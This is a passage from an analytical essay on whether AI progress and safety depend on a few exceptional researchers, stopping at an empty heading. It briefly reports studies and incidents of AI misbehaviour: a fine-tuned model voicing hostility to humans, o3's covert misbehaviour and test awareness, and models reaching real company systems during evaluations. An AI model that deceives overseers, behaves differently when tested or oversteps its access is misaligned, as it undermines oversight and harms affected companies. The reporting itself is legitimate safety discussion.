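The most detailed reply answered an easier question, in which a random group of researchers quit and the labs don't rush to replace them. It estimated that about 94% of researchers would have to leave. Anthropic, for example, would go from about 1,000 researchers to about 60.

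An example with illustrative round numbers shows why the figure is so large. Suppose two thirds of progress comes from better software and one third from more compute, and that software progress is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers. To halve total progress, software progress has to fall to a quarter of its current rate, since 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2. The number of researchers therefore has to fall to a sixteenth of its current level.

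The result is very sensitive to these numbers. In the reply's simulation, the necessary reduction was 6.6-fold at the 20th percentile and 69-fold at the 80th. If software accounts for only half of progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland thought, the model implies that losing every researcher would only just halve progress. This can't be right, because somebody has to design and supervise the larger training runs. The person who made the estimate acknowledged this and warned against trusting the model when almost everyone has left. The estimate also assumes that people hand over their work before they leave, although it makes some allowance for lost knowledge.

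Others who replied thought labs depend on far fewer people. One attributed the vast majority of any lab's success to a very small number of people, "probably in the low dozens", and guessed that about 100 at each lab are very difficult to replace. Some of these 100 have a vision for a research direction that nobody else has. Others wrote a large piece of software that everyone relies on and only a few dozen people in the world could have written well.

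Another person replied that top researchers are 10 to 50 times as valuable as the worst researcher in good standing. This compares the best with the worst instead of the median, so it is less far from the AI Futures model than it sounds. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the median taste and almost 14 times the taste of someone at the 0.1th percentile. None of these people offered data, and the one who suggested 10 to 50 times also doubted that the amount of labour at the labs was a serious bottleneck.

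It's quite possible that a few dozen people account for most of a lab's success and that most of its staff could leave at random before progress halved. Both can be true only if the best people can fill in for one another. If each of thirty people made a separate, essential contribution, losing a random half of the staff would mean losing about half of those contributions.

Imagine instead a lab of 1,000 researchers with ten critical jobs, such as choosing the training data or deciding which large experiments to run. Only three people can do each job well, and they are a different three for each job. If all thirty quit, the lab loses only 3% of its staff but can't do any of the ten jobs well. If a random 3% quit, on average it loses about one of the thirty. Even if a random half quit, each job has only a one in eight chance of losing all three of its people, so the lab can still do about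 nine of the ten jobs well. If a random 94% quit, it can do only one or two well.

Coelho noticed that the estimate didn't directly answer his question, because it didn't measure how quickly someone else could learn one of the critical jobs. If all thirty people quit, the lab in the example would have a terrible month, but it might recover within a year if several hundred others were nearly as good or if it could hire from a rival.

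Elon Musk's company xAI has unintentionally tested part of this. By February 2026, six of its twelve founders had left, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Tony Wu, who had led the reasoning team, and Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, left within about a day of each other. The person who made the sixteen-fold estimate had cited xAI as evidence that labour isn't so important, because it stayed moderately competitive with far fewer researchers than its rivals. But xAI also had a lot of compute. And founders who leave after a few years have already helped to choose the methods and hire the staff, so if xAI keeps up with its rivals, that won't show that it could have started without them.

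### Why pay differs more than ability

Salaries seem to support the view that a few people matter enormously. Brookings' *Researchers united* reports packages of $5 million or more a year for standout researchers, and repeats a technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world once knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the AI talent market the most intense of his career. He thought it might stay that way, given the economic value these people create and how much OpenAI spends on compute.

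Rosen's superstar effect can turn much smaller differences in ability into such salaries, as long as one person's work reaches a large market and quantity can't easily make up for quality. In Epoch AI's essay on superstar researchers, Anson Ho compares wages across jobs to show how much market size matters. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, because any number of people can watch the same film. A truck driver at the 90th percentile earns only 1.4 times the median, because a driver can carry only one load at a time.

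In Ho's example of a lab with room for ten large experiments, the superstar gets three insights, while very good researchers get only two of them, however many the lab hires. Suppose each insight is worth $100 million to the lab (an illustrative figure, not Ho's). The lab should then be willing to pay up to $100 million more for the superstar, who alone can provide the third insight. The other two insights are worth $200 million, but a very good researcher who asks for most of that will lose the job to someone who can find the same two for $1 million. The superstar could therefore earn about a hundred times as much as a very good researcher while producing only 1.5 times as many insights.

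The superstar's pay would fall sharply if there were several such researchers. Ho mentions a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers look for ideas as if they were picking apples. Each searches independently and finds new ideas at a rate proportional to how many remain. If the first researcher finds half of the ideas within reach, the second finds a quarter and the third an eighth. Another equally good researcher soon adds very little, but a better one can find ideas that the others can't, just as a taller picker can reach higher apples. Real researchers divide up the work and think differently from one another, so each additional researcher's contribution probably shrinks less steeply than in the model.

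Altman's remark about compute suggests another reason for high pay. In the AI Futures model, taste multiplies what a lab gets from its experiments. If somebody directs $1 billion of experiments a year and gets 10% more from them than the next candidate would, the difference is worth about $100 million of compute. The same person at a university with $100,000 of compute would add only $10,000. Researchers' pay can therefore rise with their employers' spending on chips, even if their ability doesn't change. Ho expects superstar earnings to become even more important as more people use AI and experienced researchers direct more AI systems.

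Competition between labs adds to this. If Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI who can bring a model forward by a month, Meta gains a month and OpenAI may lose one. The gap between them would then change by two months, but the industry as a whole may be no faster. A LessWrong writer argued that labs earn most of their profit in the short time before competitors match a new model, so releasing slightly earlier can be very valuable. The writer suspected that taste varies fairly smoothly between researchers and that small differences in taste lead to large differences in profit.

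Labs could also be wrong about how good their recruits are, or about how much quality matters, as Ho points out.

### Meta and DeepSeek

Meta has put the most money behind the idea that a few people can transform a lab. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in spring 2025. That summer it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some offers allegedly reached $100 million.

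The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*. Meta had a new family of models less than a year after the hiring began, but it hadn't taken the lead. In late September 2026, Anthropic's models held the top two places on the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. OpenAI, which had lost several researchers to Meta, kept releasing some of the most capable models.

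In a June 2026 podcast interview, Zuckerberg still held that AI doesn't need hundreds or thousands of researchers and that "a dozen or a couple dozen people" could make progress, according to *Zuckerberg: a Dozen AI Researchers Can Drive Breakthroughs* (2026). Meta's results don't show whether he is right. A new group needs time to build its tools and learn to work together, and Meta might have fallen much further behind without the new recruits. But Meta also changed its leadership and greatly increased its spending on compute at about the same time, which makes the recruits' effect hard to isolate. The recruits also knew what had worked at their previous labs, so Meta was paying partly for that knowledge.

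DeepSeek, by contrast, had mostly hired young people who trained in China. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the researchers named on its papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described its staff as new graduates of top universities, doctoral students and people with a few years' experience, and said there were no inscrutable wizards among them. Anyone with an idea could use its training computers without asking for approval.

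Liang said that one of DeepSeek's best-known innovations, a way to reduce the memory a transformer needs while it generates text, began with a young researcher's personal interest. The company then formed a team around the idea and spent months making it work. A lab that gave compute only to famous researchers might never have tried it.

This is good evidence that a lab doesn't need to hire famous researchers, but weak evidence that ordinary ones are enough. The best graduates of China's top universities are highly selected, and some may have excellent research taste despite being unknown outside the company. DeepSeek's hiring may mainly show that it found exceptional people before its rivals started bidding for them.

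DeepSeek also built on other labs' work, including the transformer and OpenAI's o1. But Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still used much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently couldn't just copy what richer labs had learned. Richer labs can also copy smaller competitors, especially those that publish their models, and people who change jobs take ideas with them.

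All this makes it hard to infer the quality of a lab's researchers from the quality of its models. DeepSeek's staff probably could not have produced such impressive models without building on other labs' work. But Meta also had others' work to build on, since it could study DeepSeek's published methods while it was making its offers.

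## Whether AI safety depends on the best, the typical or the weakest researchers

A lab that lost its best people would probably make slower progress, but its AI wouldn't necessarily be less safe. Safety might depend on one researcher's brilliant idea, on what most researchers believe, or on whether somebody checks a setting before running a test.

### Strong-link and weak-link problems

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, who writes Experimental History, distinguishes strong-link problems, where the overall result depends on the best contributions, from weak-link problems, where it depends on the worst. Music is a strong-link problem because people listen to the songs they like and ignore the rest. Cars are a weak-link problem because excellent spark plugs won't help a car with a broken transmission. Food safety is another, so inspectors do more good by removing dangerous food than by making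 the safest food safer.

Suppose ten people each try their own approach to a problem, and one success is enough. One of them has a 30% chance of succeeding and the other nine have a 1% chance each. The chance that at least one succeeds is 36%. If another person with a 1% chance replaces the best one, the team's chance falls to 10%, and it would need about 35 more people like that to get back to 36%.

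Now suppose the ten people each build one part of a system, and every part has to work. If each person has a 99% chance of getting their part right, the system has a 90% chance of working. If one of them has only an 80% chance, the system's chance falls to 73%. Replacing one of the 99% people with somebody who never makes mistakes would raise the system's chance only from 90% to 91%.

The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of wages and production on this second kind of calculation in 1993. He called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a careful worker's value depends on their colleagues. Raising one person from 80% to 99% adds 17 percentage points to the system's chance of working if the other nine are at 99%, but less than 3 points if the other nine are at 80%. Firms with good workers therefore gain the most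 from hiring another good one. So quality still matters a great deal in a weak-link problem, but one excellent researcher can't make up for weak colleagues.

The same task can be a strong-link or a weak-link problem depending on how hard it is. In Mastroianni's example, any competent doctor can remove a wart, but someone with a terminal illness needs an exceptional doctor because average treatment won't save them. Much of the disagreement about alignment is over whether it is hard enough to need exceptional researchers or easy enough for competent ones to solve.

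Mastroianni thinks science is a strong-link problem, since people eventually drop bad theories and keep good ones. He therefore dislikes peer review, which he says takes up about 15,000 years of scientists' time every year and discourages unusual ideas as well as bad ones. By the same reasoning, funders of alignment research should accept many poor projects to get one that works.

A reader of Experimental History objected that Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism had catastrophic effects. The reader concluded that publishing science is a weak-link problem, while funding it is mostly a strong-link one. Someone else replied that understanding the world is a strong-link problem, and that making sure everyone believes the right things is a separate, weak-link one. AI safety divides in a similar way. Finding a method that keeps very capable AI under control may take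 only one success, but every lab that builds such AI then has to use the method correctly.

### The case that only the best can solve alignment

By 2022 Yudkowsky thought that the field of AI safety was making almost no real progress because people had chosen problems they could appear to succeed at. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that another billion dollars would produce "mostly noise".

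Yudkowsky didn't expect much from paying famous scientists $5 million each to switch to alignment. He argued that such people usually made their names in fields where it soon becomes clear whether a result is right, and that they might do worse without that feedback. They may also have chosen those fields because their talent would be easy to see there. He thought they probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties were, and that neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad. He conceded that very talented people in their twenties who were genuinely interested and had done the reading had a better chance than someone picked at random. He had slightly more hope for promising large payments to anyone who had already done good work.

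But somebody would have to decide who gets those payments, and if funders can't recognise good alignment work without Yudkowsky's help, they would still need his help after the work was done. They could wait to see which ideas held up, but if the first serious failure kills everyone, as Yudkowsky expects, the most important evidence would come too late.

Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, gave another reason for pessimism in *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack* (2023). If researchers "stacked", a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. Soares thought that each new researcher with a real vision set off in a new direction instead. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, didn't speed up each other's work, and adding a third such person didn't speed up either.

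Even if researchers did all work in the same direction, they might not get much further. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two teams can double the output of ordinary goods by doing the same thing twice, while a second copy of the same research paper adds almost nothing. For a strong-link problem, Soares's observation may even be good news. Ten people with ten different approaches will finish no sooner than one of them would alone, but there is a better chance that at least one approach works.

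Soares also gives a toy example of why adding people might not help. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. People can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them all at once. The other 100 are four long pieces that each take 25 years however many people join in, perhaps because each idea depends on the one before. Even with unlimited staff, the job takes 25 years. Finishing sooner would require someone on each long piece who could think it through faster. If alignment research is like this, exceptional researchers can shorten it even when adding more competent ones no longer helps.

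Soares invented these numbers, and he modelled the long pieces on mathematics and theoretical physics. Engineering work is usually much easier to divide among people. How much exceptional people matter therefore depends partly on whether alignment still needs a new theory or is already mostly engineering.

### Looking where the light is

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the field selects people for the wrong work. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) begins with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth calls this "streetlighting" and thinks most AI safety researchers do it.

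Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice tries to get an AI to reveal what it knows, even when someone could tamper with the sensors that people would use to check. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AIs argue with each other to help a person judge the answer. He produces some small results, so he stays and keeps his funding. Wentworth thinks Bob hasn't made any progress on the problems that matter, but it is much easier to see that Bob has results than to tell whether they are useful.

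This selection can quickly change which problems a field works on. Suppose 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one, and after a year funders keep only those with results. If 5 people on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one have results, the field goes from evenly divided to eight to one in favour of the easy problem, even if everyone worked hard and honestly.

Alice may be just as able as Bob. Funders willing to pay for several years of failure could have kept her, so Wentworth's example may show a problem with funding rather than with talent. But he also thinks that people avoid hard problems even without pressure from funders. They glimpse the difficulty, see no way to begin, turn to something easier, and then find reasons to justify it. He thinks better researchers would do this less because they would see a way to begin.

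Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. Many people had come into the field through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. In his experience, these were ordinary science and engineering students from ordinary universities. He thinks the hard problems require roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a "physics postdoc", although he himself has only an undergraduate degree. He has tried training people instead, and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

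One reviewer on LessWrong argued that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people at MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers. The reviewer also thought that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was people sensibly choosing problems they could make progress on. Another reviewer liked Wentworth's account of how people avoid hard problems, but thought that researchers with good taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve alignment directly.

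The critical reviewer also repeated Leo Gao's point that most of the work in many fields is bad and a few people do good work anyway. If alignment is a strong-link problem, a lot of bad work does little harm unless it displaces good work. Wentworth thinks it is doing so, because funding and encouragement go to people like Bob. Neither he nor his critics measured how often people leave hard problems, or whether those who leave are more able than those who stay.

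### What researchers can learn by experiment

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) after leading alignment work at OpenAI, wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) in reply to *AGI Ruin*. He agreed that many alignment projects avoid the key difficulties, that relatively few researchers work effectively on them, and that people will have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he argued that they can learn from experiments before then, by building toy versions of alignment failures and trying to understand the inner workings of models better.

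The kind of researchers AI safety needs depends largely on how much they can learn from experiments. If they can learn a lot, a competent researcher can find something useful without being a genius. Otherwise, someone has to work out the answer by careful thought, and few people may be able to do that.

Christiano also thought that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. He was discussing whether people could check research done by AI, but the point applies to human research too. If he is right, a few people could have the ideas while many others test them. If Yudkowsky is right that hardly anyone can recognise progress in alignment, the field is an unusual exception.

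Christiano thought MIRI's failure to find a theory was weak evidence about how hard alignment is. Society had put very little work into the problem, and he thought MIRI would probably have failed at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had expected a small group, not a large industry, to build real AI. So far the industry has made most of the progress, which is some reason to doubt Yudkowsky's sense of how research works.

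Yudkowsky had also proposed a test of ability, writing that a core alignment researcher is someone who could have written *AGI Ruin* without prompting, and that apparently nobody else had. Christiano replied that the essay was mostly rhetoric or teaching, and that others had no particular reason to write it. ARC had already published a report with at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity. A commenter added that nobody expects climate scientists to have discovered climate change themselves before they can help with it. The test measures independence of mind, which may well be useful, but someone could fail it and still solve a problem that Yudkowsky pointed out.

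Later experiments support Christiano's view that people can learn about alignment failures in advance. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported that they had trained a model to write insecure computer code without warning the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible results, and those researchers found the real one highly surprising. OpenAI researchers later showed that training such a model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its normal behaviour. None of this work required a theory of minds, and many people with access to a model could have run the first experiment.

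Other results show the limits of this approach. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that a new kind of training had reduced covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 from 13% of tests to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested. The researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement, and a model's behaviour in a test it can recognise is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

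People also disagree about whether this kind of work counts as alignment research. The LessWrong post *PSA* claims that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and lists ARC, parts of Google DeepMind, one new organisation and some scattered individuals. One reply counted a few hundred people by including those who align existing models or study why they misbehave. In March 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the total at about 300, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning capabilities. Because definitions vary so much, these figures don't show whether the field has grown.

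The narrower count makes sense if methods for today's models will stop working on much more capable ones. One commenter on *PSA* argued that nobody can test a method on a superintelligent AI without building one, which could be fatal if the method fails. The respondent who counted a few hundred people described a gradual alternative, in which researchers align slightly superhuman systems and keep improving their methods, but acknowledged that this could fail if AI becomes more capable too quickly.

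Commenters also argued about whether theory or experiment usually comes first in science. Einstein derived general relativity from a few principles, long before many of the observations that confirmed it. The physicists who built the first nuclear piles knew that a chain reaction would grow if each fission caused, on average, more than one other. But they had to measure that average, because it depended on details such as traces of impurities in their materials and couldn't be calculated from theory alone. One outstanding theorist could matter more than everybody else if alignment is like relativity. The recent experiments suggest it is more like the nuclear piles, in which case a few people have to know what to measure, but many more can do the measuring.

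### The median researcher problem

Wentworth also argues that the typical researcher matters more than the best or the worst. He thinks the ideas that spread in a field are mostly the ones that appeal to its median researchers, and calls this the median researcher problem. His example is a field where most researchers understand statistics poorly. The best researchers can see that a popular result is worthless, but the others cite it and teach it to students.

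Ordinary researchers outnumber the best ones, but influence isn't equally divided, so the argument can't assume that the larger group decides what spreads. Under Lotka's rule, the top 5% of authors write nearly half of all papers, and laboratory leaders decide what their staff work on and whom to hire. A laboratory whose median researcher understands statistics badly can still do careful work if its leader insists on it.

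Wentworth also assumes that median researchers can't tell good work from bad. Psychology seems to support this, since many of its well-known results failed when others repeated the experiments. He points to a gap in average IQ, of roughly one standard deviation or more, between students in fields with this problem and students in fields without it. But psychologists also study noisy behaviour that is hard to measure, and the public is eager for answers, so the field's results could be unreliable whoever works in it.

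Incentives could also explain why bad methods last. Theodore Sterling warned in 1959 that psychology journals rarely published negative results, so many of the positive ones might be flukes. Little changed for half a century. One of Wentworth's critics recalled a researcher who knew that the foundations of their work were shaky, but saw no alternative because everyone in the field worked that way. Such a person needs journals and employers who reward careful work, rather than more ability.

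Researchers can often see whether a method works even if they don't understand it. Most AI researchers had ignored neural networks for years, but they quickly changed their minds after one won an image-recognition competition in 2012. Average researchers can copy a capabilities method once it produces a better model. No similarly simple score shows whether an AI can be controlled, so the median researcher problem should be worse in alignment.

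As a rough example, suppose a field has 100 researchers. The best ten always recognise good work, and the other 90 do no better than chance. A sound idea then gets 55 supporters, the best ten plus half of the others, while a flawed idea gets 45. The two ideas get similar support even though the best researchers never make a mistake. If half of the 90 follow the best ten instead, the sound idea gets about 78 supporters and the flawed one about 23. So the typical researcher doesn't have to become much better at judging ideas, as long as they know whose judgement to trust.

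Wentworth concluded that a small community of unusually able people could outperform a whole field, because good ideas would spread more easily in it. Several critics found this self-serving, since he was writing on a forum whose members tend to think of themselves as such a community. One pointed out that academics have to do much more to get published than forum users do. Another thought that a field whose results fail to replicate is at least making claims that someone can check. Fields where no such failure is possible are more worrying. A small group of alignment theorists, however able, may never discover a mistake they share if nothing they write can be tested.

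### Ordinary errors

In July and August 2026, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their models had entered real companies' computer systems during evaluations. Developers run evaluations partly to learn what damage a model could do, and they normally try to keep the model away from real systems during the test. In these cases, configuration mistakes let the models reach those systems.

The incidents show the harm ordinary errors can do, but not that the staff lacked ability. Excellent researchers misconfigure software too, and a lab runs so many tests that even a very low error rate will eventually produce a mistake. A lab that runs 500 evaluations a year and sets each one up correctly 99.5% of the time has a 92% chance of making at least one mistake that year.

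Hiring people who made half as many mistakes would still leave the chance at 71%. Keeping the same people but adding an independent check that caught nine out of ten mistakes would lower it to 22%. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation would change if staff copied the same faulty settings into every test. But for routine work, a decent checking procedure can easily help more than a large improvement in ability.

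An exceptional engineer can still help a lot with this kind of problem. They could design a test system that connects to the internet only when two people switch the connection on, which would make everyone at the lab less likely to make a dangerous mistake. One contribution like this can remove a weak link for everybody, if people use it and don't turn it off when they are in a hurry.

Small errors also become more harmful as models improve. A gap in a test system may be harmless for years because no model can find or exploit it, until a new model does both within hours. Safety will therefore probably become more of a weak-link problem as AI becomes more capable, even if finding a way to align it remains a strong-link problem.

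Labs can also be weak links. If five labs are building very capable AI and one ignores a precaution that the other four take, the researchers at the careful labs may not be able to prevent the resulting harm. They could publish their safety methods and make them easy to copy, but they can't force a competitor to use them.

### Whether ability favours safety at all

Better researchers could make AGI less safe if they speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Suppose that, at current speeds, making AGI safe needs 8 more years of research and building it needs 10, so the safety work finishes two years early. If better researchers double the speed of both, safety takes 4 years and AGI takes 5, and the margin falls to one year. If they double only the speed of capabilities research, AGI arrives in 5 years, three years before anyone knows how to make it safe. If they double only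 the speed of safety research, the margin grows to six years.

More generally, if capabilities research speeds up c times and safety research s times, safety finishes first only if:

8/s < 10/c

So c can be at most 1.25 times s. The result also depends on which work started ahead. If safety needed 12 years instead of 8, it would be two years late. Doubling both speeds would cut the delay to one year, so better researchers would shorten the dangerous period without removing it.

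Some safety work won't go faster with better researchers. Governments take time to pass laws, and a test of how a model behaves over a year takes a year. Suppose 2 of the 8 years of safety work can't be shortened and the other 6 are research. If all research went twice as fast, safety would take 3 + 2 = 5 years and AGI would also take 5, so the margin would disappear. If research went three times as fast, AGI would arrive eight months before the safety work was finished. A general rise in researcher quality is therefore worse for safety than the simple calculation suggests.

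Where the best researchers work may matter more than how good they are. Suppose there are 300 alignment researchers, as *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated, and ten people join them who each do the work of ten. Research effort rises by a third. If doubling the effort makes research only about 1.4 times as fast (λ = 0.5), alignment goes about 15% faster and takes about seven years instead of the original 8. If the same ten people joined 3,000 capabilities researchers at frontier labs, they would speed up that work by less than 2% and bring AGI forward by about two months.

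So an exceptional person may change the order of events much more by joining the smaller field. This assumes that someone excellent at capabilities research would be equally good at alignment, which Yudkowsky doubts, and that their alignment work doesn't speed up capabilities.

Soares has criticised researchers who justify work that helps both fields by saying that it helps alignment more. In his toy example, alignment takes at least 25 years because of the four long pieces. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it forward by two years leaves too little time, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of divisible alignment work. The project's value therefore depends on whether it shortens the slowest part of alignment research. But if there is no such slow part, and the gap between the two fields is mostly ordinary engineering, the same project could easily be worthwhile.

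Employers also decide whether to use their researchers' ability for safety. Wentworth describes a hypothetical chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and consults two clearly intelligent safety thinkers. One thinks racing is incompatible with safety, while the other's views might allow it on a generous reading. The chief executive adopts the second thinker's views as company policy and keeps racing. He would probably have done the same if both thinkers had been twice as able.

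Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they could then build AGI without solving it either. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for scientists.

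## How well exceptional researchers can be identified in advance

An employer who wants exceptional people to work on AI safety has to choose them before they have done their best work. Psychologists judge a selection method by its predictive validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance. Validity ranges from 0, which is no better than a lottery, to 1, which means the scores rank everyone perfectly. A method between the two can raise the average quality of recruits a good deal and still miss most of the exceptional applicants.

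### What a correlation of 0.4 can do

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 30 places, and their application scores correlate 0.4 with their research ability. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 30 scorers average about 2.3 standard deviations above the applicant mean. If scores measured ability perfectly, those 30 would be just as far above the mean in ability. With a correlation of 0.4, they average only about 0.9 standard deviations above it (0.4 × 2.3). The rest of their lead in scores came from luck or from qualities that don't help with research.

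Ten of the 1,000 applicants are in the top 1% for ability. Selecting by score admits about two of them and misses the other eight. A lottery would admit 0.3 of them on average, so the score is about six times better than chance. About five of the 30 people admitted are less able than the average applicant.

Admitting fewer people wouldn't help much. Taking ten people instead of 30 would raise their average ability from 0.9 to 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, but only about one of the ten would be in the top 1%. If the programme took 100 people, it would get about four of the best ten, and the 70 extra people would average 0.6, not far below the first 30. If each standard deviation multiplied research taste by about 1.5, as in the AI Futures model, a typical member of the first 30 would have only about 13% more taste than one of the other 70.

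The example assumes the score works equally well at every level. If all the strong applicants get nearly full marks, the score will miss even more of the best.

### Interviews, work samples and ability tests

A validity of 0.4 is about as high as any single common hiring method achieves. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of decades of hiring research that became the standard reference. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that most methods still work, but considerably less well than people had thought.

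| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

A year later, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported a newer estimate for ability tests of only 0.23, from 113 studies carried out this century. One possible reason is that modern jobs involve more teamwork, which depends less on the ability these tests measure. Ability still predicts how well people learn, so a test may be more useful for choosing trainees than experienced staff.

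These are averages, and some vary a lot between workplaces. The validity of structured interviews ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings. Sackett and colleagues calculated that combining six methods would reach a validity of 0.61, which would admit nearly four of the best ten in the example above instead of two.

Nearly all of this evidence is about ordinary jobs and measures overall job performance, often using supervisors' ratings. These ratings may be a poor guide to who will have the idea that changes a field. Supervisors may also struggle to judge people more able than themselves, as Yudkowsky argued. So a validity of 0.4 could well be optimistic for predicting exceptional research.

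### The people nobody hired

Much of the fall in the estimates comes from a dispute about how to account for applicants who were never hired. Employers have performance ratings only for the people they hired, whose scores usually vary less than those of all applicants. This effect, called range restriction, makes a good test look worse than it is. In the example above, the score correlates 0.4 with ability among all 1,000 applicants, but only about 0.15 among the 30 who get in.

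Researchers correct for this by adjusting the correlation upwards. The size of the adjustment depends on how much scores vary among applicants, and only studies that tested applicants can measure that. About 80% of the studies tested existing employees instead. Earlier reviews generally calculated an adjustment from the studies of applicants and applied it to both kinds. Sackett and colleagues thought this was a mistake. Employers had hired the existing employees for other reasons, often before the test was available, so their scores should vary nearly as much as applicants'. Sackett and colleagues recommended making no adjustment without good information about how large it should be.

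In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) replied that missing information about range restriction doesn't mean there was none. They cited older reviews in which the two kinds of study gave similar correlations, which suggests that range restriction affected both about equally. For ability tests, employees' scores typically varied only about 70% as much as applicants'. Oh and colleagues would rather estimate the variation among applicants from national data than assume no correction is needed.

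Sackett's group accepted that range restriction can be serious when an employer hires a tenth of applicants or fewer and selects them on something very similar to the test. Those conditions are unusual in the data on ordinary jobs, so the group's lower estimates seem reasonable there. But they could easily apply to a research fellowship that admits 3% of its applicants largely on one score. If such a fellowship finds no correlation between its scores and its fellows' later work, the scores may still be useful.

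The dispute over the validity of ability tests matters less for finding exceptional people. Even if the old estimate of 0.51 were correct, a programme that used a test to select 3% of its applicants would admit fewer than three of the ten best applicants.

### Olympiad contestants

Mathematics offers a better test of whether people show exceptional research ability early. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé traced the careers of about 4,700 people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The contestants are school students, who attempt six very hard problems for a maximum of 42 points.

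Each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics papers later in life and 4.5% more citations. A ten-point lead over another contestant therefore predicted about 29% more papers and 55% more citations. Gold medallists were about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as people with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. These are large differences to predict from a nine-hour exam, especially since all contestants are already among the best in their country. Even so, almost no gold medallists win a Fields Medal, and most contestants don't become mathematicians.

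Among mathematics olympiad contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries went on to write about a third fewer papers than those from rich countries and received fewer than half as many citations. They were also less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics. The olympiad had already identified these people, so better tests wouldn't have helped them. They may have needed a visa, money for a doctorate, or a supervisor who knew the field. A funder who looked only at their publications would underestimate them.

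The olympiad results don't show that high scorers would make the best AI researchers. Agarwal and Gaulé counted mathematics papers, so a contestant who became an excellent AI researcher could appear unproductive in their data. Olympiad problems have known solutions that a good student can find in an afternoon, so they hardly test research taste. A medal can also bring opportunities, which may explain part of the difference in later output.

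### Precocious children

In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University. He gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance test meant for students several years older. School tests can't separate a child in the top 1% from one in the top 0.01%, because both get nearly everything right. On the SAT, their scores can differ by hundreds of points.

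David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and colleagues later followed the children into middle age. Among those in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning, 4.1% held tenure at a major research university. In another group of 320, who had scored in the top 0.01% for mathematical or verbal reasoning, 44% had doctorates and 7.5% had tenure at a research university by age 38. The comparison is rough because the groups differed in age and in what they were good at. Still, it is evidence against the idea that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold.

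The children weren't a random sample of able people. The study also offered many of them faster-paced courses and advice, which may have helped them later. Even in the top group, more than nine in ten did not get tenure at a research university, though many chose business, law or software instead. The study doesn't show how useful a test score at 13 is once an employer can see what that person has done by 25.

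Early tests also miss people. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman began a similar study of about 1,500 Californian children with high IQs. He tested William Shockley, who later proposed the eight hurdles to publishing a paper, and Luis Alvarez, but neither scored high enough to be included. Both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and none of the children in the study did.

### Fellowships that reject almost everyone

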